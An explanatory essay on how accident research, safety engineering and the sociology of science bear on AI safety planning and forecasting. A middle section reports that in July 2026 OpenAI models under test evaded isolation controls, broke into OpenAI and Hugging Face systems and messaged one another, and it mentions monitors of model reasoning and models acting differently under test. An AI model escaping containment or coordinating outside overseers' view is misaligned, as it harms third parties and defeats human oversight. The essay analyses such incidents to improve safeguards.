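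Developers in the trial overestimated their time savings by 39 percentage points, but this figure is harder to apply to other surveys because it comes from only 16 people using the tools of early 2025. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Subtracting 39 points from the results of a 2026 survey would therefore be no more justified than taking them at face value.

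## Safety engineering and accident research in AI safety planning

METR's first measurement of how AI affects programmers was out of date within about a year. Research on accidents has gone out of date more slowly because it covers things that change less than AI models do, such as deadlines, shared equipment and warnings that nobody passes on. Sociologists and engineers have studied these for decades in nuclear power stations, aircraft and chemical plants. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI named several causes that accident researchers had described long before. It is harder to judge whether a safety planner should have acted on that research beforehand, because almost any accident looks predictable afterwards.

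### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in.

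A university is complex but loosely coupled, since the rest carries on if one lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine and spread before the operators understand what is happening. Perrow called the result a normal accident because he thought it inevitable in such systems, even if rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

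Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems were almost impossible to manage well, because they need central control and well-rehearsed responses to cope with the tight coupling, but also people on the spot who can improvise to cope with the complexity.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage both, including air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, and even a junior sailor can stop flight operations. People report small mistakes, including their own, and their superiors treat these as early signs of something worse.

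Neither side could easily prove the other wrong. Perrow predicted that accidents would happen but not when, so a plant that has run safely for 20 years does not refute him. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and some of these may have been lucky. Carrier crews also rehearse the same operations repeatedly, whereas an AI company has a new model to test every few months. But a company that tests software can often follow both sides' advice with little effort, by pausing a test between stages and letting more people stop it.

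### A hazard analysis of one test

The engineer Nancy Leveson turned ideas like these into a procedure. She treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. She defines a hazard, roughly, as a system state that will lead to an accident if outside conditions are bad enough (quoted in Dobbe 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four steps of her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

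Suppose a company is testing whether a new model can break into computers. The test should run on a machine with no outside connection, but the engineer in charge starts it before anyone has checked that the machine is isolated.

The analysis begins with the losses people want to avoid. Here the main one is damage to somebody else's computers. The hazard is that the model can reach those computers during its break-in attempts.

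Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information they get back. The engineer can start and stop the test. She should receive a report on the model's isolation before the test and an alarm if the model contacts anything outside. Another team looks after the network, and the engineer's manager sets the deadline.

The analyst then goes through the commands and asks how each could be unsafe. Dobbe lists four ways:

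| How control can fail | In this test |
|---|---|
| Somebody gives an unsafe command | The engineer starts the test although the check found an open connection |
| Nobody gives a necessary command | The model reaches the internet and nobody stops the test |
| The command comes at the wrong time | The engineer starts the test before the check |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The test keeps running after another team reconnects the network |

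The last step is to ask why a sensible person would do any of this. According to Dobbe, Leveson found that accidents often happen when the person or machine in control has a mistaken picture of the process. The engineer may believe the machine is isolated because it was isolated last week, unaware that the network team has since opened a connection to install some software. Each team may think the other does the check. The engineer may also skip the check because it takes a day and her results are due tonight.

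These explanations lead to specific requirements. The software could block a test until somebody has checked that machine, and any change to the network could void the check. One named person could be responsible for the check. A monitor on a separate system could stop the test if the model connects to anything outside the test environment. If the company only told the engineer to be more careful, all three explanations would still apply.

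An older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, could easily miss this problem. The analyst lists the ways each part or step can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. In the imaginary test, the machine is working exactly as the network team configured it, so the analyst might not list its behavior as a failure.

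STPA does not require probabilities, so analysts can use it when the probabilities are unknown. But an analyst who finds 40 hazards with it still has to decide which ones to spend money on addressing.

### Who proposed these methods for AI, and the response

Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI and concludes that the people who build and regulate it have yet to absorb most of them. This is his impression from reading research and policy proposals, but it is consistent with how rarely AI safety papers include evidence from deployed systems. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, makes a similar complaint.

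One of his examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Journalists focused on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators agreed that her behaviour was the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures against the inattention that automation encourages. A company should expect people's attention to wander when it asks them to watch a machine that rarely needs help.

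Rismani and colleagues wanted to know whether AI companies might use such methods. In the summer of 2022 they interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The interviewees liked the structure that both methods offered, and several liked that STPA starts from the people who could suffer harm.

Interviewees also expected adoption to be slow. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Product teams earn credit for launching products, and risk reviews delay launches. Some companies made the reviews optional, and the people who found a problem often had no power to fix it. Interviewees wanted proof that STPA works before they invested in it. Some doubted that anyone could draw a useful control structure for a language model, because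 people use one for so many purposes.

These were first impressions. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes and discussed it for another ten, and none of the interviewees were experts in safety engineering. The study therefore gives reasons to expect slow uptake but does not measure it. Dobbe himself warns that it would be naive to think AI developers can apply the methods straightforwardly.

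### The incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They also exchanged messages, although they were supposed to work separately.

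Several of the causes OpenAI names concern its own organisation. In late May, one of its teams noticed models leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or what they meant, so they fixed the faults they knew about and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warning signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

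OpenAI's internal tests also lacked some of the safeguards that protect its customers, including the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

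A second incident followed on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that a gap in OpenAI's network settings gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

The September incident resembles the imaginary test more closely than the July one does. In July, OpenAI had already tested the isolation, but the models combined unknown flaws in another company's software. A check beforehand would probably have found nothing wrong.

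The table matches the causes in July with older ideas.

| Cause that OpenAI named | Older idea | Change it points to |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings in May did not reach the right people | High-reliability organisations follow up small failures | Clear rules on whom to tell and who can stop a test |
| Monitors did not run on the tests | Leveson analyses the whole system, including how people operate it | Monitor tests as well as products |
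| Models combined unknown flaws in a shared service | Perrow expected failures to interact in unforeseen ways | Share fewer services between tests |
| Models kept trying tasks that no model had ever solved | Leveson traces most serious software accidents to flawed requirements | Tell models when to give up |

The last cause mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in their messages were among those 198.

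The older literature anticipated the kinds of cause that OpenAI found, but it was less useful for predicting what the models would do. Perrow wrote about failures that combine by chance, whereas these models were searching for flaws and telling one another what they had found. Computer security researchers assume an intelligent attacker, so their work is more useful for predicting such behavior. Still, Leveson's definition of a hazard already includes bad outside conditions, so an analyst could have planned for the isolation to fail without knowing how.

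Such a table is easy to draw up after the event, and Perrow's ideas are broad enough to fit most accidents. Four years earlier, Dobbe had recommended audits, systems for reporting problems and monitoring for signs of rising risk, which strengthens the case. But a forecaster also needs to know how often companies ignore warnings without an accident following.

Suppose investigators find ignored warnings in 90% of companies that have had a serious incident, and would find them in 80% of companies that have not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so a planner who had put her own company's risk at 2% should hardly change her estimate on learning that it ignores warnings. If the figure for companies without an incident is 30%, the ratio is 3 and her estimate should rise to about 6%. Accident investigations can provide only the figure for companies that have had an incident. The Berkeley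 group studied organisations without accidents, but they chose exceptionally good ones, so their work does not show how often ordinary companies without an incident ignore warnings.

### Safety cases

Since July OpenAI has borrowed another method from dangerous industries, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how well safety cases suit the most advanced AI, and dates their formal introduction in the British nuclear industry to 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

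A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. For the imaginary test, the claim could be that the model will not damage anyone else's computers. The argument is that the model is isolated from those computers, and that if the isolation fails, a monitor will stop the model before it does any damage. The evidence could include today's check of the isolation and a rehearsal in which the monitor caught a harmless escape attempt.

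The argument also has to show that the two protections will not fail together. Suppose the isolation fails in 5% of tests and the monitor misses 10% of escapes. If these failures are unrelated, the model gets out unnoticed in

5% × 10% = 0.5%

of tests. But suppose half of the faults that break the isolation also disable the monitor, perhaps because both depend on the same network. The figure is then

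5% × (50% + 50% × 10%) = 2.75%,

which is more than five times as high. Perrow's interactive complexity is a reason to expect such connections.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to a serious alarm in time, the run would pause automatically.

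The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

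A British safety case failed badly in 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the work had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, so they did not look hard for evidence that it was unsafe.

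An AI company could easily make the same mistake with a model that resembles its last one. A veto helps only if a manager is willing to use it against colleagues who want the run to go ahead, and the reviewers in OpenAI's proposal are its own executives. OpenAI does sometimes accept delays. It held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and it says the new requirements slow its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi writes that the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI implemented "the real versions" of it, though perhaps still not enough. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could provide outside reviewers.

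A common objection to applying safety engineering to AI is that AI lacks the failure statistics and stable designs of aviation or nuclear power. If a model passes n independent tests without a serious failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a company would need to run about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure, and start again with every new model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI acknowledges that new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

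This is a strong objection to precise claims about how a model will behave, but a weaker one to claims about the company. Managers can check whether the monitors are running, who receives an alarm and how quickly someone can stop a test, and these things need not change with each model. According to IT之家, OpenAI says it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The British nuclear industry also had no long record of failures to rely on when it adopted safety cases, less than ten years after its first commercial power station opened. But reactor designers understood their machines much better than AI developers understand their models. It is therefore easier for an AI safety case to show that sensible precautions are in place than to show that they are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes the method as immature and says nobody yet has a reliable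 way to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems.

### The cost of ignoring a finding

Safeguards use a lot of resources. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that OpenAI's models use in the monitored work. A planner who thinks an accident is very unlikely may reasonably decide against such a safeguard.

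Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the risk is above 3%.

| Risk of the loss | Expected loss it prevents | Gain after paying 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | −1 |
| 3% | 3 | 0 |
| 6% | 6 | 3 |

A planner who puts the risk at 2% should not buy the safeguard. If a study of accidents gives her good reason to raise her estimate to 6%, she should buy it, and if she ignores the study she loses 3 in expectation. If the study justifies raising the estimate only to 2.5%, she loses nothing by ignoring it, because she would decide against the safeguard either way.

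She may doubt that a finding from nuclear power or aviation transfers to AI. Let q again be the probability that it does. Her estimate of the risk is then about 2% + q × 4%, and her expected gain from the safeguard is

100 × (2% + q × 4%) − 3 = 4q − 1.

The safeguard is worth buying if q is above one quarter, so she can be right to act on the finding even if she thinks it probably does not transfer.

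The opposite mistake is less serious in this example, but a planner who buys the safeguard when the risk really is 2% still loses 1 in expectation. Making this mistake three times loses her as much as ignoring one study that should have changed her mind, so she can't act on every alarming comparison with Chernobyl.

The same method gives a rough test of whether OpenAI's monitors are worth their cost. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of a test and always prevents the loss, it is worthwhile at a 6% risk when the loss would be more than 3.3 times the cost of the test, and at a 2% risk when it would be more than 10 times. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, which probably cost far more than 10 times as much as the tests. But the calculation should use the risk that a careful planner would have estimated in June, before anyone knew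 the break-in would happen.

The decision also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose only 40 of the 100 would fall on the company and the rest on others, as some of the harm in July fell on Hugging Face. Even at a 6% risk, the safeguard would then save the company only 2.4, less than its price of 3. A company that counts only its own losses would not buy it, even if its planners had read the research carefully. The problem is worse for safeguards against biological misuse, because outsiders would suffer nearly all of the harm.

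## Why research communities filter outside evidence

A company that bears only part of the harm it causes may read the accident research and still not act on it. Researchers have proposed many other reasons why outside findings have so little effect, from the way grants work to lack of time. Each reason calls for a different remedy. Showing AI researchers a finding can help if they have never seen it, but not if they have seen it and think the method is worthless.

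### Different standards of proof

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn which problems are worth solving, and what counts as a solution, from shared examples of good work. Two communities with different examples can disagree about whether a result proves anything, even when both are careful. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina described such differences between laboratories in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). Particle physicists spent much of their time working out how their own detector might mislead them. When a procedure failed, molecular biologists were more likely to vary it and try again than to find out why.

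If AI researchers filter outside evidence because of their standards of proof, they should discount a finding more when its method is unlike their own, whatever the result. Technical researchers' weaker preference for studies of people fits this. But Bo and colleagues asked researchers which kinds of studies of people they would like to do, and found no significant overall preference for numerical data over interviews or for experiments over observation. The only clear preference was for studying people in real settings rather than laboratories.

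The cases are mixed on whether numerical evidence is accepted more readily. Forecasters can easily put an estimate of the brain's operations per second into a spreadsheet. Leveson's hazard analysis produces no probabilities, and people at AI companies wanted proof that it worked. But Hinton's forecast left out the share of their day that radiologists spend reading images, which is also a number.

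### Defending a field's authority

Scientists compete for money and public trust, so they have an interest in who counts as a scientist. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, uses the term boundary-work for how scientists describe science to set it apart from rival activities. One of his examples is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when paid scientific posts were scarce.

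Tyndall had two rivals, the Church and the engineers. Against the Church, he presented science as useful and based on observation. He even encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for one hospital's patients and doctors would compare death rates before and after, but nobody carried it out. Against the engineers, whose steam engines seemed to owe little to scientists, he presented science as theoretical work worth doing for its own sake.

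Judging outsiders' errors more harshly than insiders' is a sign of boundary-work. Papert called Dreyfus an amateur for his errors but passed over the failure of Simon's chess forecast. Dreyfus recalled that colleagues in AI didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus publicly criticised deep learning, and one AI researcher told him to use conference papers instead of magazine articles. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, replied that he and others had been saying the same thing for years and were trying to do something about it. Neither reply shows that Marcus was wrong, and a critic can be right without offering a better method.

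Boundary-work does not explain every rejection. Papert's arithmetic about checkers would have been correct no matter who had made the mistake. The theory also fits badly with forecasters who sought outside help, such as Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts about the brain. It could accommodate his case if neuroscientists lent the forecast authority instead of competing for it, but if both welcoming and rejecting outsiders count as support for the theory, these cases cannot test it.

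### Gaps between specialties

Outside evidence can go unused without being rejected, because the researchers who need it never come across it. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell blamed this on the way universities organise disciplines. Departments tend to hire and promote people who work near the centre of their subject, so specialists crowd together there and leave gaps between subjects. Campbell wanted researchers to choose narrow specialties that overlapped, like the scales of a fish, so that together they could cover everything without anyone having to know it all.

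In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson connected findings from two groups of medical researchers who hardly ever cited each other. One group had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts the blood supply to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

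If researchers overlook a finding because they haven't heard of it, they should accept it fairly readily once somebody points it out. Amari's early work on training multilayer networks fits this explanation, since few Western researchers knew of it. The same thing can happen inside a company, as when OpenAI's leaders did not hear about the warnings one of its teams had noticed in May. Dreyfus's case does not fit, because AI researchers had read him closely enough to write a long reply.

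Researchers who work where two fields meet can form another specialty instead of closing the gap between the fields. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) examined about 856,000 neuroscience papers published between 1970 and 2019, of which 3% used AI terms. From the 1990s, the AI papers drew mainly on technical subjects instead of biomedical and clinical research. Their authors became increasingly isolated from other neuroscientists in the co-authorship network, and a few specialised journals published most of this work.

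Fontaine and colleagues counted only journal articles, although many AI researchers publish at conferences. They also studied how neuroscientists use AI, which may differ from how AI forecasters use neuroscience.

### Teams that stop listening

Engineers have long joked about "not invented here", the belief that nobody outside the team could have a good idea. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) studied 50 project teams at one company's research centre. Managers rated each team's performance from 1 to 7. On one day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers and scientists also listed everyone they had talked to about work.

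| Average time members had spent on the team | Average performance |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

They summarised the pattern with the curve

performance = 4.89 × X^0.27 × e^(−0.10X),

where X is the average number of years on the team. The term X^0.27 rises as people learn to work together, and e^(−0.10X) falls as something else goes wrong. The curve peaks where 0.27/X = 0.10, at 2.7 years. Katz and Allen fitted it to moving averages, which makes the pattern look tidier than it is for individual teams. The age of the engineers explained very little of the decline once Katz and Allen allowed for time on the team.

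*The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) found that, among teams that had been together for at least two and a half years, the longer-standing ones talked less to professionals outside the company. It also found that teams became cut off from important sources of information inside and outside their organisations. The published version of the study, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), reports that members of long-standing teams talked less to one another as well, which contempt for outsiders would not explain. Perhaps they had settled into a routine, or their projects had become less interesting.

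The finding does not easily apply to AI. Bo and colleagues' survey respondents had worked on AI safety or ethics for only 4.4 years on average, and NLP papers became more inward-looking while many newcomers were entering the field. Newcomers can pick up old habits, but that can happen without anyone staying on the same team for five years.

### Careers and grants

A researcher may value an outside method but find it too risky to use. In 2016, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua analysed 18,476 proposals to an Australian research funder. The more widely a proposal ranged across distant fields, the less likely it was to win a grant. This could mean that specialist reviewers mark down what they don't understand, or that broad proposals are harder to write well.

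In a 2017 study, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but recognition came late and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A researcher who needs a job in three years therefore has a reason to write more conventional papers.

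Concerns about careers and publishing seem to affect human research in AI safety and ethics less than one might expect. In a survey by Bo and colleagues, respondents rated the effect of career concerns at only 0.9 out of 4 and publishing concerns at 1.0, far below lack of time. These averages don't show that some students had supervisors who opposed such work, and they exclude anyone who had already left.

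*Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its three co-authors felt alienated from computational AI research and found a more welcoming group of technology scholars based in Stanford's school of education. If many people leave in this way, AI research loses some of those most likely to bring in findings from other fields. Three people's experience cannot show how often that happens.

### Incentives to predict early or late dates

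Critics of early dates for human-level AI point out that optimism attracts money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. He went on to lead a European project with a planned budget of about a billion euros, but it did not produce the simulation. Fear of a rival can also attract money. When Japan began its Fifth Generation computing project in 1982, American companies and the US Defense Department launched large programmes of their own. Some American computer scientists later admitted privately that colleagues may have exaggerated the threat to get government support.

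Some pressures work in the other direction. Researchers who remember earlier collapses in funding may regard a distant date as the respectable answer. In the late 2010s Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, all said that human-level AI was far away. Only two years earlier, Hinton had told people to stop training radiologists, so one person can make both bold and cautious forecasts. Universities and non-profits may also benefit from warning that a technology is dangerous, because people then come to them for advice.

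In the survey on economic growth, AI experts and economists expected almost the same AI progress by 2030, and machine-learning experts and economists made almost identical forecasts for METR's 2025 trial. If having a stake in AI strongly influenced forecasts, the experts' answers should have differed from the economists'. These comparisons do not rule out bias among company founders, who have the most to gain, and economists may have taken their views of AI from AI experts.

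A forecaster's motive also does not show that the forecast is wrong. At least one person who was sceptical in 2019 has since conceded that the enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, were right about the direction.

### Past victories over sceptics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more sympathetic explanation in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Neural-network researchers spent decades hearing that their method could not do things it later did. When somebody now tells them that it cannot predict crime or job performance, they tend to assume the critic is another uninformed outsider who will soon have to admit being wrong.

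Up to a point, this is a reasonable way to learn. Suppose a researcher remembers ten claims that a neural network could never do a certain task, eight of which proved false. A simple rule for estimating a probability from a short record adds one to the number of failures and two to the total, so the chance that the next such claim is false is

(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%.

The researcher makes a mistake when she applies the 75% to a different kind of claim, such as "hospitals will still hire radiologists". The ten earlier claims were about what a network could do, so they are weak evidence of how hospitals will act. She may also remember the sceptics who were wrong better than those who were right.

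This explanation fits Hinton well, since he had helped revive neural networks in 1986. But it cannot be the main reason people expected too much from AI in METR's trial, because the economists had had no similar success and were just as optimistic.

### AI safety as a close-knit community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper traces how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, take a job at an AI company and still get most of her ideas about AI from the same people.

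Money and friendship strengthen these ties. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving, which employed Carlsmith and Cotra under its former name, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers live and work close together, and some date or share houses. Much of their work appears on forums instead of in journals, partly because even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper.

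Ignoring evidence from other fields has done some visible harm. Researchers in NLP complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, ignore the established conferences and reinvent existing methods. Other researchers have compared work on scheming by AI models to studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which scientists who wanted to find language were too quick to see it. Most academics, in turn, dismissed research on aligning AI as a fringe interest until recently.

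*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the work of Ahmed and colleagues as pointing to a risk of monoculture, in which everyone thinks alike. Neuroscience entered Cotra's forecast through a trusted colleague, as one would expect in a close-knit group. But some of the harshest criticism of the forecast also came from within the community. Yudkowsky, whose writing helped start the field, rejected the whole approach, and Hobbhahn argued for earlier dates. A small community may therefore overlook an outside field and still disagree strongly about the evidence it does consider.

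### When it makes sense to ignore other fields

Nobody can read everything, and papers from an unfamiliar field take longer to judge. Suppose a forecaster needs one hour to assess a paper from her own field and five hours to assess one from another field. If one paper in 20 would change her forecast in either case, she will find a useful paper every 20 hours on average in her own field and every 100 hours in the other. She should keep reading in her own field until she is unlikely to learn anything from the next paper.

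The same reasoning can favour either field. Cotra and her colleagues studied the brain at length but relied mainly on one paper for algorithmic progress, so another week studying algorithms would probably have helped more than another week studying neurons.

Relying on reputation also saves time. Independent researcher Alex Altair told Transformer that he had to vet strangers who applied to join his team but could skip much of the vetting for people he knew. This is less efficient if those acquaintances have all read the same forum than if they bring different information.

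The best-known argument for ignoring other fields is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods using ever cheaper computing, chiefly search and learning, beat methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge of a subject improves a program at first, but the program then stops getting better, and one with less built-in knowledge and more computing power eventually overtakes it.

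Sutton's examples were chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep Blue's victory at chess also fits his lesson.

### Does the bitter lesson apply to forecasts?

Sutton's lesson is about building systems. A go program can play millions of games and learn from each result, and cheaper computing lets it play more. Hinton's forecast about radiologists concerned a single outcome ten years away, so no amount of computing would have let him practise on it.

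Human knowledge also plays a different role in forecasting AI's effects than in building AI systems. A chess program's designers can ignore how chess masters think because it has no effect on whether the program's moves win. But a hospital's need for a radiologist depends partly on the hours she spends talking to other doctors, so a forecaster who ignores those hours leaves out part of what he is trying to predict.

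Narayanan and Kapoor think Sutton's argument does not hold outside tasks with clear right answers. They cite a team of data scientists working on car loans who struggled even to define what their program should predict. They also report that complex models have difficulty beating simple statistical ones at predicting social outcomes. One commenter agreed that some language-processing tasks are narrowly defined but said that the field as a whole is not, and that language and vision seem narrowly defined only to people without expertise in them. Their essay dates from 2022, and AI systems have since become much better at language, but that progress does not make the future of a profession any easier to foresee.

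The lesson does help with forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In a retrospective, Alexander attributes most of the progress since 2020 to growth in computing, as Cotra had expected. The lesson can also apply to forecasting when there is plenty of data. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about 40 years of weather records, beat a leading physics-based system on most measures. But there are no comparable records of how advanced AI affects professions.

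In three of the cases, people who expected capable AI to have a large practical effect were wrong at first. Hospitals kept their radiologists, novices with AI did no better on the main laboratory measure, and experienced programmers seemed to work more slowly with AI. Newer tools probably do help programmers. A forecaster who relied on the bitter lesson may therefore have been wrong mainly about timing, but that is still a serious error for anyone deciding whether to train as a radiologist.

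### Comparing the explanations

No single explanation fits all the cases.

| Case | What happened | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Hinton's forecast left out most of their working day | Gaps, past victories | Defence of authority: nobody attacked the evidence |
| Dreyfus | AI researchers read his work and rejected it | Defence of authority | Gaps |
| Multilayer networks | Few Western researchers knew of Amari's method | Gaps | Past victories: the method had yet to prove itself |
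| Brain-based forecasts | Forecasters sought out neuroscience but neglected algorithms | Scarce attention, badly spent | Defence of authority |
| Economic growth | Economists relied on historical precedent more than Davidson did | Different standards of proof | Incentives: AI experts and economists expected similar AI progress |
| Novices in the laboratory | Forecasters expected too much help from AI | Gaps: few had studied tacit knowledge | Past victories: virologists had none |
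| Programmers | Economists and AI experts made the same mistake | None | Incentives, past victories |
| Accident research | Staff liked the methods but expected slow adoption | Careers: product teams earn credit for launches | Defence of authority |

Filtering cannot explain much of the error about programmers, because nobody had yet run a comparable trial on experienced people working on their own projects. The error about the laboratory trial was also mainly due to missing evidence. Older work on tacit knowledge gave forecasters a reason for caution, but they could not have predicted from it that about 5% of novices with AI would succeed.

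The evidence for the explanations is also uneven. Surveys and citation counts give direct evidence from AI about standards of proof, lack of time and money, and gaps between specialties. Ahmed and colleagues described the habits of the AI safety community itself but did not measure how those habits affect forecasts. The evidence for boundary-work comes from well-documented disputes, which people remember partly because they were so bitter. The accounts of incentives and past victories rest on examples, and the comparisons with economists count against their strongest versions. The findings about long-standing teams and interdisciplinary grants come from outside AI and apply to it only by analogy.

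Researchers could separate some of these explanations by showing AI forecasters the same finding and varying at random whether it is attributed to a computer scientist or a sociologist, and to a benchmark or a set of interviews. If the author's field changed how far forecasters moved their estimates, that would point to a defence of authority. If the method changed how far they moved, that would point to standards of proof, although some of that effect could be justified. If neither mattered and the forecasters had not known the finding, the cause would be gaps or scarce attention, and telling them about the finding would be enough.

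## Methods for bringing outside findings into an AI forecast

The simplest way to get outside findings into a forecast is to bring people from several fields together, reward them for accuracy and let them try to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose questions covered threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Enough time has passed to score some of the answers.

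### The tournament of 2022

The tournament had 169 participants and ran from June to October. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A similar post by Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers, but her table includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so Williams must be right.

Participants began by forecasting alone and then worked in teams, revising their numbers over four stages and writing down their reasons. The institute offered prizes for good written arguments. It could not check forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 in time to award prizes for accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring for those. Participants also had to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best predictions earned the highest scores.

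Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others think, which helps only if the others are right. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

These were the median forecasts for AI:

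| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Avital Morris, writing with the institute, says that participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much after four months of argument as they had at the beginning. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon show them to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

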